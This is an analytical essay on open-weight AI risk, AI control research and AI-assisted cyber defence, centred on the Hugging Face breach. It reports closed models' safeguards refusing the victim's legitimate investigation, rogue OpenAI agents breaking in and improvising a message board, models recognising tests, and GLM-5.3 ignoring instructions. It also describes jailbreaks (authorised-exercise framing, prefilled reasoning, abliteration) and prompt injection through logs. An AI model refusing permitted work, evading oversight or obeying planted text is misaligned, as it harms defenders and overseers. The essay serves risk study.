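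Interpretability can also help evaluators decide how far to trust a reassuring result, as it did in Anthropic's blackmail test of Claude. Before publishing the weights, an open-weight developer could suppress its own model's signs of recognising a test in the same way and see whether the model behaves differently. The developer couldn't rely on the result from Claude, because a different model may not recognise the same tests. Vetted partners could do this kind of work during a delay like Z.ai's, if the developer let them record and alter activations as well as use the model.

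Control researchers can quickly tell other operators what to watch for. For example, anyone who runs agents can now check whether those agents have turned a shared service into a message board, as OpenAI's did. A company that plans to use the next open-weight model can set up permissions and logging before the weights are released. Probes take slightly longer because the company has to train them on the new model's activations, but it can prepare the training examples in advance.

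A lead of a few months is too short to put in place the protections that would matter most once the weights are public. Developers have to filter training data before pretraining. If a closed developer discovers a dangerous ability in March and an open-weight developer has already finished pretraining a similar model, the discovery can only help the open-weight developer improve its next model. In the four months after a warning, researchers are also unlikely to develop a tamper-resistant safeguard, which years of work have not yet produced, or a way to certify a model as safe by reading its goals from its activations.

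Publishing this research can shorten the lead of closed models. A detailed account of how a closed model acquired a dangerous ability would help defenders, but it might also show competitors how to reproduce that ability. Researchers can reduce this risk by widely sharing the warning and the test for the ability, while sharing the training method only with a smaller group.

The researchers' findings will matter only if they can still change the release decision. An open-weight developer that announces a release date two weeks away has to be ready to miss it if a test goes badly the day before. It would be easier to hold the developer to that if it said beforehand which results would make it withhold the weights.

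## Whether controlled AI systems can defend against uncontrolled ones

OpenAI's monitors can't stop a stranger from misusing a downloaded model, but an AI system that OpenAI controls might help protect the stranger's victims. Shlegeris made this point in his reply to Dickson, and Kokotajlo and Alexander rely on versions of it. If they are right, control research could reduce the danger from models that nobody supervises, even if its methods are never applied to those models.

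### How the defence would work

Before an attack, a controlled system could find software flaws for people to repair. During an attack, it could read a company's logs faster than the staff can and identify the intruder. Over time, controlled systems could also compete with uncontrolled ones for money, computing power and scientific discoveries. This competition would mainly hold back a misaligned system that is trying to gain power, and would do little to stop a person who has one copy of a model and only wants to cause damage.

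Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large attempt to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. That number doesn't show how many of the flaws have been repaired.

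The defence argument holds only if the defenders have more capable systems than the attackers, or more computing power to run them, and act before the damage is done. The companies that run the best systems also have to let those systems help with defence.

### What defence would add to the worked example

In the earlier example, control research lowered the yearly chance of disaster in each of 20 supervised deployments from 1% to 0.1%. It didn't reach 200 unsupervised deployments with a 0.5% chance each, so the total risk fell only from 70.0% to 64.0%. Suppose now that controlled systems also help to defend against the unsupervised ones and halve their chance of causing a disaster, to 0.25%. Then

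chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (0.999)²⁰ (0.9975)²⁰⁰ ≈ 40.6%

| Yearly chance for each supervised deployment | Total risk without defence | Total risk if defence halves the unsupervised chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no control research) | 70.0% | 50.4% |
| 0.1% (with control research) | 64.0% | 40.6% |

The research's direct effect on supervised deployments lowers the total by 6 percentage points, and defence lowers it by another 23. Defence would match the direct effect even if it reduced the unsupervised chance by only about 18%, from 0.5% to 0.41%.

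If each unsupervised deployment has only a 0.05% chance of disaster, the direct effect is instead larger than the effect of defence. The direct effect lowers the total risk from 26.0% to 11.3%, and halving the unsupervised chance lowers it further to 6.8%. Defence is therefore most valuable in the situation that worries Dickson, where unsupervised deployments cause most of the risk.

The halving is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real effect. It could be close to zero if defenders act too late.

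### How Hugging Face investigated its attackers

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security system detected them. That system uses a language model to sort through alerts, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. 华 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* that this took hours instead of the usual days.

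Hugging Face first tried leading closed models for this analysis, which involved sending them real attack commands and malicious code, but their safeguards interfered. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the investigation as an attempt to build an exploit. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the attackers' data and any exposed passwords within the company.

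Accounts differ on whether GLM-5.2 helped stop the attack or only helped explain it afterwards. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the company used the model to contain the attack very quickly, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) describes the model as part of a review after security staff had contained the intrusion.

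The case is good evidence that AI can help defenders, but it counts against the expectation that closed models will protect everyone else, because the attackers were a closed developer's own agents and the closed models refused to help the victim. GLM-5.2 was also probably weaker than the agents it was investigating. CAISI rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, while most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. Reading logs evidently takes less skill than breaking in, so a defender doesn't need the stronger model for every task.

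Other defenders have had the same trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests. It lists a request to scan a program called OpenWorker among those that Fable's safeguards flagged.

These refusals are meant to stop attackers, who have fooled models by claiming to do defensive work and whose requests can look identical to those of defenders, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. But Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant quoted there, argues that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers can get capable models elsewhere.

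AI providers can vet the customer instead of judging each request. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, recommends this sort of controlled access and opposes removing the safeguards. But vetting works best before an attack, and a small organisation may never apply. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own servers.

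### What control research contributes to defence

Hugging Face's defence didn't obviously depend on control research. A company can use AI to read its logs without any method for containing a misaligned model, so not every success of defensive AI is a reason to credit control research.

Control matters more when the AI needs access that could do harm. A defensive agent may have to read passwords, rewrite code or shut down servers. If the operator can't trust it, a person has to approve every step, which gives the attacker more time. Monitoring and restricted permissions could let the agent do the routine work alone and leave only the dangerous steps for a person.

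The attacker may also try to hijack the agent by planting instructions in text that ends up in the logs. In CAISI's hijacking tests, attacks tailored to GLM-5.2 succeeded more often than they did on American closed models. An operator can reduce this danger by having one agent read the logs and allowing only a second agent, which never sees the raw text, to make changes.

The newer GLM-5.3 has a different weakness. The security research firm Irregular repeatedly told it not to reproduce code from memory, but it did so anyway to get the right answers, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. An agent that ignores instructions while repairing a hospital's network could cause an outage. Defenders who use such a model therefore need some of the same controls as a company that builds one.

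### How far GLM-5.3 has narrowed the defenders' advantage

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their assessment of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026, about a month after Z.ai released the weights. They concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had become publicly available, and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people. They added that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

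Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports results from ExploitBench, where a model attacks flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be luck. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on a harder set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of how a program runs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos in 6%. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded in none.

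The researchers also used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. In one session, over the course of a day and with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

In another test, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40. When a software company announces a fix, it also shows attackers where to look, so defenders must act quickly to protect users who haven't installed it. If half of the users without the fix install it each week, about 97% are still exposed after eight hours and 6% after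 four weeks. Automatic updates would help those users much more than finding flaws faster would.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. Uren (2026) thinks the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands. According to 华, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since begun Cyber Shield, a programme to deploy AI-driven defences nationally.

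GLM-5.3 refused openly malicious requests in Anthropic's tests, but it complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the task as an authorised security exercise. Writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it raised this to 92%, and an abliterated version complied every time. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on, and customers can't abliterate Claude because its weights aren't public.

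Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent evidence is useful. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and estimated that it was about four months behind the best American models. Irregular found a larger difference when models had to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. A defender with full use of Astra would probably still have the better system.

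Most defenders don't have the lead that closed models hold over open-weight ones. As Kumari points out, the American models in CAISI's comparison included some that only vetted users can get, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3. A bank in a trusted programme may be four months ahead of its attackers, but a hospital that uses the ordinary version of a closed model, with its security functions blocked, may be behind them. The average lead of closed models is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular victim can defend itself.

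### Attacks outside the laboratory

In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios didn't report how much damage the attack did, how much of the work the agents performed, or which model they used. "Open-source" could refer either to the model or to the software that connects it to tools.

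In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers to use open-weight models to secretly find unknown flaws and to run long romance and investment scams with little human help. He wants the debate to move beyond keeping the best models away from attackers.

Others think the evidence doesn't justify the alarm. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after the release of its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is useful evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a victim often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face didn't know at first that its attackers came from OpenAI. A month is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out a major attack and for others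 to trace it.

### Why defence may be slower in biology

Defenders have an advantage in software because they can copy a repair to millions of computers. Amodei worries that attackers will have a strong advantage in biology. In his July statement for Anthropic, he writes that capable models may be able to help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he writes, giving the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply covid-19 vaccines.

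A delay matters so much because a number of infections that doubles every five days grows about a million-fold in 100 days (2²⁰). Even if an AI system designed a vaccine on the first day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to the population.

The best reply is that other defences can work before a vaccine is ready. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and the attacker still has to do difficult laboratory work. If an outbreak happens anyway, masks and cleaner indoor air work against many airborne viruses, including new ones. Measures that stretched the doubling time to ten days would reduce growth over 100 days from a million-fold to about a thousand-fold (2¹⁰). Warp Speed is also less discouraging than Amodei suggests, since American regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of its launch. AI might shorten some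 of the remaining steps.

This reply shows that defence is possible, but much of it depends on what governments and companies do in advance. AI can help to design better masks or detect an outbreak sooner, but it can't make a DNA supplier check its orders or make up for a missing stockpile once people are ill. The pre-release tests that Amodei wants can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could respond.

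The difference between domains limits how much defence could reduce the risk in the worked example. Suppose that half of each unsupervised deployment's 0.5% chance of disaster comes from biology and that defence does nothing there. Even if controlled systems prevented every other kind of disaster, the chance would fall only to 0.25%. If they prevented half of the others, it would fall to 0.375%.

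### Whether broad access favours defenders

The July 2026 industry letter, as reported by CBS News, argues that open models strengthen defence because "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" when attackers use advanced AI. *When guardrails go wrong* calls Hugging Face's experience a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions. Z.ai makes the same case for GLM-5.3, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". Its GLM models have found flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

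But publication also gives the model to attackers, and Amodei is right that defenders may not always gain more from it than attackers do. The argument for publishing is strongest when attackers already have a comparable model, because withholding it from defenders then protects nobody. The argument is weaker when the model is more capable than anything attackers can get, because publication would give it to both sides, whereas a programme like Glasswing could at first give it only to defenders.

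Restricted access also has a drawback, because someone has to choose which defenders get it. Glasswing could reach the maintainers of important software, whose repairs protect everyone who installs them, but it could not easily reach every organisation that might have to investigate a break-in. A developer could reduce this problem by offering its strongest model to maintainers first and then releasing an open-weight model for ordinary defensive work. GLM-5.2 was sufficient for Hugging Face's investigation even though more capable models existed.

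Broad access to AI models helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software maintainer can use a newly published model to find a flaw the same day, but a vaccine manufacturer has to build or convert a factory, and an attacker can act before the factory is ready.

### The limit set by computing power

An attacker who downloads a model's weights still needs computing power to run the model and software that lets it act. According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert has criticised opponents of open weights for assuming that a download is enough to reproduce a model's effect in the world.

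Tom's Hardware suggests that cost may be the biggest obstacle for malicious users. It estimates that GLM-5.3's weights take up 306 gigabytes of memory, and that the model needs about as much again to store the context of a long task. Running it would take roughly eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422.

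This probably overstates the obstacle. The estimate is for a machine handling one stream of text, but hosting companies process many requests at once, which makes each one much cheaper. Some attackers can also avoid paying to remove the safeguards by using a version that someone else has altered. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to abliterate GLM-5.3-Flash, but several developers had released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

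The limit is more serious for someone who wants to run many copies. A thousand copies of GLM-5.3, each on its own rented machine, would cost about $22 million a month. If one machine could run 50 copies at once, the cost would fall to about $440,000, which a wealthy criminal group might be able to pay. A hosting company might notice a customer renting that much hardware for an attack. An uncontrolled system could also try to steal computing power, as OpenAI's agents might have done after they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

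Large AI companies can afford to run far more copies of a model than most attackers can, which helps when the work can be divided. For example, they can search thousands of programs for flaws in parallel, while an attacker with one machine works through a few. Amodei wants to preserve a similar advantage between countries by keeping advanced chips out of China, but this would not affect the hardware attackers can already rent.

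Some harms need very little computing power. Even at Tom's Hardware's high estimate, 100,000 tokens of advice about a laboratory method would take 17 minutes and cost about $8. A single machine would be enough for an attacker who needed only that advice, and the defenders' thousands of chips would not speed up vaccine production.
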